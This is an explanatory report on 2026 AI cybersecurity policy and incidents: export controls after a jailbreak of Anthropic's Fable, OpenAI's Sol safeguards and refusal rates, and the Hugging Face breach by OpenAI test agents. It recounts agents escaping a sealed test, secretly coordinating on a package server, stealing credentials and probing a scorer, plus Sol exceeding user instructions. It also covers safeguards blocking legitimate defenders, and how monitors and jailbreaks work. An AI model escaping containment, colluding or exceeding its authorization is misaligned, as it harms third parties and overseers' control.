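Lutnick did not explain the security concern in detail in his letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce. He also said that such a letter did not require a review by other departments and that none had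 taken place.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export controls. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected them to fears that Chinese users could access Mythos, though an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. The *Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

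Security researchers objected almost immediately. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. It had over 40 signatures by the evening of June 14, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* put the number at 100, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by June 16. The signatories argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

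Stamos said the White House was alarmed that Fable could write proofs of concept, which are small demonstrations that a flaw is real. According to the letter, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could also write them. Stamos said only the Mythos models could then build fully autonomous attack chains. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said the prompts were designed for defensive work. She thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

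In tests described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic found that several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result agrees with Moussouris's account, and none of the officials quoted at the time described a more serious finding.

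The researchers had the stronger argument about Amazon's jailbreak. Their evidence is less relevant to whether someone will find a worse one, and Anthropic itself expected that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually. But if that possibility justifies an order, it justifies restricting every powerful public model, which was Anthropic's main complaint. The jailbreak also does little to explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had a vetted group of users and its cyber safeguards already lifted. Concern about who those users were would explain it better.

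### How access came back

Vetted defenders regained access first. On June 26, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) counted around 100 of these partners. Fable stayed offline, so for several days the only version available was Mythos 5, which lacked Fable's cyber safeguards. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, took this as a sign that the government was still wary of general release, even with Anthropic's limits in place.

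On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on July 1. Glasswing's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating wider access with the government.

Anthropic had by then trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale is based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds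 of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work.

Later in the year, Anthropic opened its restricted models to applicants it had not picked itself. It widened access to Mythos 5's cyber capabilities in August, partly through security companies' products, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes. On October 6, it introduced three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

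| Level | Who can apply | What it is for | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organizations whose testers do offensive work | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | The highest-risk testing of critical infrastructure | Up to 25 |

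Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant to that program. Fable and Mythos are still the same model in their November versions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### The pressure on OpenAI

The government already had a voluntary alternative when it restricted Fable. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had issued on June 2, developers could give officials access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree with them on "trusted partners" to receive it early. After the Anthropic order, declining to take part looked riskier. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not use the voluntary process.

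On June 26, the day Mythos 5 returned to its first users, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request. A company in its position could not know in advance which jailbreaks the government would consider serious enough to justify an order, or how to appeal one. On August 3, one week before OpenAI expanded Daybreak, five Democratic U.S. senators asked the administration to answer both questions in writing. They warned that customers who could not rely on American models might turn to Chinese ones.

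## June to July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol and the safeguards that blocked defenders

Both tiers of the August program start from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI announced on June 26, 2026, with two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. During the limited preview that the US government had requested, OpenAI told the government who its "trusted partners" were.

The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had individually approved each of roughly 20 partners. The Stack gave the same number, citing Bloomberg. Individual approval would give the government more control than OpenAI's wording suggests, since a company can share a list of customers without asking permission. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* also describes the partners as government-approved and adds that they had access to versions of the models with relaxed safeguards.

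OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said it should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The limited preview lasted 13 days. On July 9, after the Trump administration approved a broad release, OpenAI began offering Sol to the public (Quartz, 2026). In August, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an updated Sol, which it also rated High for cybersecurity, while Codex stayed on the July version.

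### Why OpenAI rated Sol High and not Critical

Sol easily passed OpenAI's tests for the High level. It scored 96.7% on 63 capture-the-flag puzzles that OpenAI had picked because GPT-5.3-Codex seldom solved them. Terra and Luna also reached High, the first time OpenAI had given that rating to the smaller models in a family.

Whether Sol had reached Critical was harder to determine, and OpenAI relied mainly on an internal test called VulnLMP. In the test, a model gets the source code of widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and tools for following many leads in parallel over several days. A crash counts only as a lead. To get credit, the model has to show that the flaw would give an attacker something useful, with evidence that a separate verifier can reproduce.

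Sol ran research campaigns that lasted for days and found credible memory flaws in hardened software. It could use some of these flaws to read or change memory, or to redirect the program, in a controlled way. GPT-5.5 had only managed to crash the software with one of them. But Sol never built a complete exploit chain, and OpenAI treated this result as evidence against a Critical rating. OpenAI thought that Sol searched widely enough but had poor judgement about which leads deserved a long effort and how to turn a crash into control of the program.

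A failure to build an exploit chain in one set of tests is weaker evidence than a success would have been. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations give a lower bound, and that better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more. Two outside groups, the security lab Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, also tested Sol before its release:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
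|---|---|---|---|
| Expert puzzles (UK AI Security Institute) | Solve expert-level capture-the-flag tasks | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| The Last Ones (UK AI Security Institute) | Complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network | 2 of 10 attempts | 7 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life (UK AI Security Institute) | Reach step 21 of 23 in a simulated network with some extra protection | 1 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
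| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit zero-days in current products | 11 of 205 challenges | 19 of 197 challenges |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attack scenarios | About 25% on average | 28% on average |

The largest change was on The Last Ones. With only ten attempts per model, the true gap could be narrower than 7 to 2, but the other results point the same way. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access to them and had been told to attack. It also warned that its simulated networks were much smaller and simpler than real ones.

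Irregular saw less progress and judged Sol's offensive skills equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. Sol found serious zero-days, including one that let read-only users of a widely deployed database change and delete its contents, but GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of them. Neither model solved any of Irregular's hardest challenges. Together, the two sets of results suggest that Sol had become much better at finishing a long attack on a weak network and only a little better at breaking into strong systems.

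OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into exploits, while writing about a third as many tokens. Each token also cost about a quarter as much, so at list prices Sol's output cost roughly a twelfth of Mythos Preview's. Lower costs help both attackers and defenders who have to search a lot of code.

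The testers also found a problem that vetting customers would not solve. Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what its user asked for, although OpenAI said this remained rare. In one case at OpenAI, a user allowed it to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it chose three others without asking and stopped the programs running on them. In a test at the UK AI Security Institute, it responded to an impossible task by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert.

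### The path of a request through the safeguards

Suppose a tester at the company that makes the clinic software asks Sol to combine the software's two flaws, the missing check and the insecure upload page, into a working attack. Sol's own training may lead it to refuse straight away. OpenAI trained Sol to help with security education, debugging and finding flaws in code when a person leads the work. It also trained Sol to refuse malicious work, such as developing advanced malware for indiscriminate use, and some work that can be legitimate but would be dangerous if misused, such as chained attacks on other people's live systems.

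OpenAI reported that Sol scored 0.981 on its test of this training with examples from real traffic and 0.998 with synthetic ones, up from GPT-5.5's 0.928 and 0.975. If these scores are the share of acceptable answers, as in OpenAI's matching test for biology, unacceptable answers on the real-traffic examples fell by almost three quarters.

The tester is asking about her own company's code, so Sol may well begin to answer. If the activation classifiers detect a pattern inside the model that suggests harmful content is coming, the answer stops appearing on her screen until a separate check clears or blocks it. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trained separate classifiers for Sol and Terra.

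A fast topic classifier also scans every conversation. It detects only whether the messages concern cybersecurity or biology, not whether they are dangerous. The tester's request concerns cybersecurity, so the system passes it to a reasoning monitor, a separate model that OpenAI trained to compare answers with a list of threats. The monitor blocks any answer in a high-risk category. OpenAI also restricts chained exploit development at this stage for people outside Trusted Access for Cyber, so the system would probably block the tester's answer here even if Sol had started to write a good one.

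Repeated requests for exploit chains can trigger an automated review of her account, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of her requests, suggest that she apply for Trusted Access, or suspend her account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

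### How much the safeguards catch

OpenAI tested the topic classifier and the reasoning monitor together on a deliberately difficult set of examples from real traffic and synthetic data. They caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases they should have caught, compared with 94.8% in biology. The cybersecurity figure was 74.9% for users' prompts alone and 79.8% for the models' answers alone.

The monitor misses about one case in five, but OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, which gives the monitor many chances to catch it. If an attack needed only five answers, and the monitor had an independent 80.6% chance of catching each one, about one attempt in 3,600 would get through. The weak point is the assumption that these chances are independent, because a jailbreak that fools the monitor once may fool it every time. OpenAI therefore concentrated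 on universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for ways around the safeguards. With the best attack it found, an attacker could at first solve 10% of the tasks in the CyberGym benchmark. After OpenAI's fixes, this fell to 0% for that attack only. Four private testing organizations also spent more than a month looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. The UK AI Security Institute also found ways past the cyber safeguards before the release.

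### What they cost legitimate users

OpenAI reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that increase came from stopping attackers, because potentially harmful activity can include a great deal of legitimate work. In February, OpenAI had published the share of its monitor's flags that were correct for GPT-5.3-Codex, at least on difficult examples. For Sol, it published neither that figure for cybersecurity nor the rate at which the model refused harmless security requests, though it did publish a similar refusal rate for biology.

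According to an OpenAI help page, Codex first shows a notice that the request needs additional safety checks and may take longer. The user can wait or retry with Luna, which is faster but less capable. If the answer fails the checks, the user sees "This content can't be shown".

An account with many recent requests that the system considers risky may face these checks on every request to Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to security. The checks end after a period without further risky activity, but new activity can extend them. This is a sensible way to slow down a persistent attacker, but security testers routinely make similar requests, so a day of exploit work may also slow a tester's unrelated requests to Sol the next day.

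### The defenders' complaint

Users had been complaining about false alarms since before Sol came out. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan (2026) counted at least ten substantial reports in Codex's public issue tracker between April and July. They came from people doing system administration, government software development and routine maintenance of their own code. One user reported that false alarms had also blocked the verification for Trusted Access, the program meant to reduce them.

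Two of the July reports concerned defensive work. One was a complaint that GPT-5.6's classifiers had made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for blue-team work (defending an organization's own systems). The other, from July 11, described safeguards repeatedly hiding answers about authorized work on local code. Vaughan's later article, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), lists everyday tasks that had set off the warning: reviewing how a program stores its passwords and keys, assessing a known flaw in a software component, and writing a program that feeds strange inputs to software. Aident's *Codex Security Says "This Content Can't Be Shown"?* describes how a defensive scan of a user's own Python code stopped partway with that message.

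Ten complaints cannot show how common the problem was, and people whose work went smoothly had no reason to file a report. But the tasks are ordinary, and OpenAI says it wants Sol to help with several of them.

The model's own refusals would have stopped most people from using it for more offensive work. In August, OpenAI tested Sol on requests for exploit chains, ways around login checks and other advanced techniques. Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, where the system-level safeguards are off. OpenAI chose requests of a kind that Sol was trained to refuse, so the results are a poor guide to everyday defence. They do show that better classifiers would have given penetration testers almost no help.

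The best-known case came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what the intruder had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands.

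The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would normally have taken, and no stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face did not name the models that had refused, so the case is not evidence against Sol in particular. The company also said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

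SANS, a security training organization, thought the refusals were the part of the incident that every security chief would recognize first. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* quotes Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence Security, who was struck that the attacker's agent had no usage restrictions while the safeguards blocked the defenders. Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it. The attack turned out to have come from OpenAI's own models, including Sol, which the company had been running in a security test with reduced refusals, so they had looser limits than the people investigating them.

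Trusted Access for Cyber could have helped, since it covers malware analysis. But teams have to apply and wait for approval, so the program is of little use to a team that discovers it needs access during a break-in.

### OpenAI's case for broad access

OpenAI called action against accounts "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and said it had started conservatively and would reduce the friction for legitimate work as it learned from real use. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a later page for developers, says the company expects the safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic. Even if that is correct, the safeguards could still block many of security teams' requests, because most traffic has nothing to do with security and the blocks fall mainly on those teams.

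OpenAI's broader answer was to apply the "defender's window" argument to the public model. It argued that even with the safeguards in place, each month that ordinary developers can use Sol to fix their code leaves fewer flaws for attackers to exploit with stronger models later. OpenAI therefore wanted to keep everyday security work open to everyone and make malicious use difficult mainly at scale. The same argument supports the defenders' complaint, because a developer who is wrongly blocked may leave a flaw unfixed.

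The argument works best for software like browsers, where the developers have the staff to fix flaws and most users receive patches automatically. It is weaker for a clinic that runs old appointment software on a poorly defended network. An attacker there doesn't need to defeat a hardened target, so Sol's seven completed attacks on The Last Ones are closer to what the clinic would face than its failure to break a browser. OpenAI's threat planning includes moderately skilled people who attack many weak targets, and its safeguards have to stop them without blocking the people who maintain the clinic's computers.

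## July to August 7, 2026: the Hugging Face breach and the pause on Astra

On July 8, 2026, the day before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, AI agents in one of the company's internal tests got onto the internet, although OpenAI had set up the test to keep them offline. Within days they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21. On August 7 it announced that Astra, its next model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and three days later it released GPT-5.6-Cyber.

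### The breach

The test was ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark on which OpenAI had compared its cyber models in June. An agent proves that its exploit works by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capability, so it ran them without the usual classifiers and relied on a sealed-off environment to contain them. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied their software packages.

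In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI dated the intrusion at Hugging Face to July 11–13. Forlini (2026) had earlier dated it to July 9 in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face*. The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used login details that were already public to enter four accounts on other services.

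Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications it hosts. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, Hugging Face later clarified that the agents had never reached its main database but had entered a smaller internal one containing five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

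OpenAI took more than a week to realize what its agents had done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attacker had reached any OpenAI data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own research systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI's first statement credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The team did discover the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but by then Hugging Face had already contained the one on its servers.

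OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He also asked OpenAI to release redacted records of the agents' actions, and told Forlini he was not sure why leading laboratories didn't routinely analyze such records.

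### Why the agents attacked

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They found that they could leave notes for one another on the package server, and they began using it as a message board. 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at its offices examining the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to leave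 much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes.

OpenAI's report described the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions, but METR concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have handed in the flags and passed. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused to take part.

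### The Black Hat talk and the missed warnings

On August 5, safety researcher Eric Wallace and security engineer Michael Dalton of OpenAI gave the first detailed account of the incident at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They traced it to a training run that began on May 7. One agent's task depended on online files it could not open, and while trying to get around this, it discovered that it could write to the package server. A few days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found the note and began to reply.

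By May 26 agents had gained indirect access to the internet, and a month later they had taken administrator control of the package server. On July 4 they overloaded it. OpenAI revoked their credentials, fixed the flaw they had used and deleted the messages, but the agents had set up a new board by July 8.

The August report adds that OpenAI staff had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. Responders traced a June 27 monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. After the July 4 outage, the people leading the response did not realize that the agents were coordinating, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that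 some of these signals should have led to an earlier response and called the incident a "warning shot".

### The models involved and the corrective steps

An internal research model did most of the damage. It was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, but never meant to release it. Sol agents played a smaller part. They used the message board, and one repeated another agent's exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server. Others read private data there or copied some of it into a public dataset.

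Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6-Cyber took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI disclosed in its August 26 report that on July 19 agents running a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, had regained administrator access to its package server. That model's later training differed from Astra's, so its conduct is weak evidence about Astra. Still, people who read only the August 7 statement that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face" could not have known about the July 19 incident.

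OpenAI shut down the research model, restricted access to its weights and temporarily stopped running ExploitGym. It removed the package server from its test environment and cut off most routes from its research machines to the internet. It also admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, which should spare Hugging Face's security team some of the refusals it met in July. OpenAI extended its monitoring of chains of thought, the written reasoning that models produce as they work. It had already been monitoring many of its own coding agents and largest training runs this way, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

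These steps slowed OpenAI's other research. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the newest models it planned to release. Dalton told the Black Hat audience that OpenAI had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

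### The August 7 announcement about Astra

OpenAI's announcement about Astra came two days after the talk and was based on new evidence. Tests over the preceding few days had shown large gains in programming and cybersecurity. On the evening of August 6, after also consulting experts, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. The finding was preliminary, and OpenAI was still testing the model. Axios went further in its August 10 article on GPT-5.6-Cyber, writing that Astra had reached critical hacking abilities, which OpenAI did not say until September 1.

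OpenAI announced these measures on August 7:

- It was putting stricter security controls around its more capable models. They included isolated environments for testing, limits on the networks and tools a model could reach, stronger protection and encryption of model weights, and more monitoring to detect intrusions.
- It was pausing those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.
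- It had begun to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors read the model's chain of thought and can call in a security team to interrupt risky activity.
- It had stepped up its attempts to break its own safeguards, and planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organizations test the model. Outside testers would get recommended security controls for their own riskier work.

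Most of these measures address the kind of failure that occurred in July, when agents escaped from a test environment that nobody was watching closely enough. Protecting the weights instead guards against theft, since anyone who copied them could run Astra without OpenAI's safeguards.

The pause was partial, since work on Astra that already met the new standard could continue. OpenAI did not say how much work it had stopped or give an end date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, said that some Astra training and testing met the requirements, while "a significant number" of workloads remained paused. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on August 28.

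OpenAI's policy can be read either way on whether a partial pause was enough. A Critical rating requires a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but the company had not yet given Astra that rating. In February, however, it had applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out that level, and the same approach to the Critical threshold would have required a halt for Astra. OpenAI could answer that it had already specified the new controls and was pausing only the work that failed to meet them. The policy doesn't say how much detail "specified" requires.

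Even so, the decision was unusual. Axios suggested it might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber concerns. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause training, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause as a possible guide for other companies, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that there was no guarantee the laboratories would give themselves enough time.

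### The charge of inconsistency

OpenAI announced the Astra pause on a Friday and released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less, the following Monday. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* argued that the release was not a reversal, although it looked like one. OpenAI paused work on Astra because the model might be Critical, and it could release GPT-5.6-Cyber because it had rated that model only High.

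This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI broke its own rules. The thresholds are based on what a model is able to do, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber looked like the riskier of the two models because of its low refusal rate, which measures willingness. The Next Web went too far in adding that the framework does not govern who gets access, since the framework allows limiting access as a safeguard. The answer also depends on the High rating being correct, and outsiders had little evidence for checking the rating because OpenAI had not yet published a system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

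The answer is less convincing about harm that no user asks for, because the thresholds don't measure how likely a model is to exceed its instructions. Sol had a High rating and still took part in the breach, and OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol. Suppose the tester at the clinic software company asks GPT-5.6-Cyber to break into a test copy of her program, and the task turns out to be impossible. OpenAI may have verified her identity and her employer's permission, but neither check would stop the model from trying to get in through the company that hosts her test server.

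OpenAI later published a test of this tendency in *Path to Astra* (2026). It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted those off-limits systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. On this measure, Astra, which OpenAI had held back, behaved better than Sol, the model underlying its new release.

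The comparison is limited because OpenAI did not report a result for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and the Astra it tested may have had more safety training than the August 7 version. The test conditions were also far from ordinary use. In another experiment, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when it ran them with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A customer is unlikely to launch tens of thousands of agents at once, many of them on impossible tasks, as OpenAI did in July.

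OpenAI's rules for its research machines are harder to reconcile with the release of GPT-5.6-Cyber. By August 18 it required its strictest security controls for all work involving either Astra or its cyber models, so their different ratings no longer led to different containment inside the company. It had only recommended that Daybreak customers run the models in isolated environments, and "strongly" encouraged them to let a second model review risky actions. It also released GPT-5.6-Cyber 16 days before it published its full report on the breach.

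OpenAI partly accepted that its thresholds did not cover the problem. In the August 18 post, it wrote that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting it. The two models' different ratings explain why OpenAI could release one and hold back the other, but they don't show that approved customers could keep GPT-5.6-Cyber within the limits they set for it.

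## August 10, 2026: two tiers and what each one unlocks

On August 10, OpenAI replaced the two upper access levels it had set up in May. Daybreak Blue took over from GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, and Daybreak Red took over from GPT-5.5-Cyber. Both new tiers use GPT-5.6-generation models. Everyone else kept the public models with their full safeguards.

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
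|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Public models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | General-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | Models trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Safeguards removed | None | Most system-level screening of cybersecurity requests | Most of the same screening, and most of the model's own refusals of advanced work |
| Safeguards kept | Trained refusals, classifiers, monitors and account reviews | Sol's trained refusals, some system-level blocks, account monitoring and usage rules | The few trained refusals that remain, some system-level blocks, account monitoring and usage rules |
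| Intended tasks | Everyday secure programming, such as reviewing code, considering likely attacks and writing patches | Finding vulnerabilities, analyzing malware, responding to break-ins and checking patches | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit development, penetration testing and red teaming |

### What Blue removes and what Red adds

Blue changes the classifiers and monitors around GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model itself. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that Blue access "removes those guardrails", but was more cautious on a help page for Daybreak customers, where it wrote that approval reduces some cyber-related blocks but does not remove every safeguard. The system can still block a request, slow it down or pass it to another model if it looks high-risk, offensive or too ambiguous.

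Sol itself still refuses some requests, and customers can usually tell these refusals from blocks by the system-level safeguards. A block produces a notice or, in a developer's own program, an error labelled "cyber_policy", while a refusal is an ordinary reply saying that Sol can't help. OpenAI's support staff can investigate a mistaken block, but they can't change how Sol was trained to respond.

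Red avoids those refusals by supplying GPT-5.6-Cyber, the retrained version of Sol. Red must also relax the outer screening, because OpenAI's monitor normally blocks chained exploit development for people outside the program, and GPT-5.6-Cyber would be of little use with that block in place. The announcement describes relaxed screening only for Blue. The AWS Marketplace listing *OpenAI Daybreak Red* describes the intended work as adapting proofs of concept, validating exploit chains and running penetration tests with an agreed scope.

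OpenAI illustrated the difference with a request for a Mac program that gets around Keychain prompts and decrypts Chrome's browser cookies. Keychain is Apple's built-in store for passwords and encryption keys. Cookies are small pieces of data that can keep a person logged in to websites, so someone who copies them can often enter the person's accounts without a password. A red team might want such a program to test whether a company's laptops would raise an alarm, but a thief could use it to steal from people.

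Sol refused this request with its safeguards on, and refused in almost the same words through Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber began to explain how to do it. With the safeguards on, the user saw Sol's own refusal rather than a system notice, so the classifiers had no harmful answer to block.

### The completion-rate test

OpenAI also measured the difference with an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It shows how often a model responds to requests for exploit chains, ways around login checks, privilege escalation (gaining greater rights on a machine) and other advanced techniques. OpenAI ran each model at the highest reasoning level available to the public.

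| Model and access | Completion rate | Completed, per 1,000 requests | Not completed, per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% | 15 | 985 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | 20 | 980 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% | 573 | 427 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% | 950 | 50 |

An approved user who moves from the public version of Sol to GPT-5.6-Cyber gets 935 more answers per 1,000 requests. Blue accounts for 5 of them, and the other 930, or 99.5%, appear only when the retrained model replaces Sol. Even the 5 may be due to chance. OpenAI did not say how many requests it tested, and in a set of 400, the difference between 1.5% and 2.0% would be two requests.

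Sol itself refuses nearly all of these requests, so lifting the classifiers can free only the few it would answer, and these numbers don't measure how much the outer safeguards would block from a more permissive model. OpenAI did not report how GPT-5.6-Cyber would do behind the public safeguards. In the company's earlier tests, which used other examples, the classifier and monitor together caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases they should have caught. At that rate, they would let through only about 184 of GPT-5.6-Cyber's 950 answers, so Red's users need both that model and the lifted safeguards.

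OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be permissive, but security researchers complained that it still kept refusing requests. It refused about two in five requests of this kind, and GPT-5.6-Cyber leaves less than an eighth as many unanswered. The difference matters more over a long job such as a penetration test. If a job needed ten of these requests and each had an independent chance of success, GPT-5.5-Cyber would answer all ten about 0.4% of the time and GPT-5.6-Cyber about 60% of the time. Real refusals are not independent, and a tester can rephrase a request, so the actual gap may be smaller, but GPT-5.5-Cyber's refusals would still often stop a job halfway.

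The Next Web concluded that the main change was in compliance, not raw intelligence. That is a fair reading of these figures, since the test measures whether a model responds, not whether the response is correct. An exploit that fails to run might count as much as one that works.

OpenAI also created the test itself to measure the reduction in refusals, and its announcement didn't include the full set of requests or the rules for deciding when a model had completed one. Readers can't tell whether a partial answer counts or whether the requests resemble what penetration testers usually ask for.

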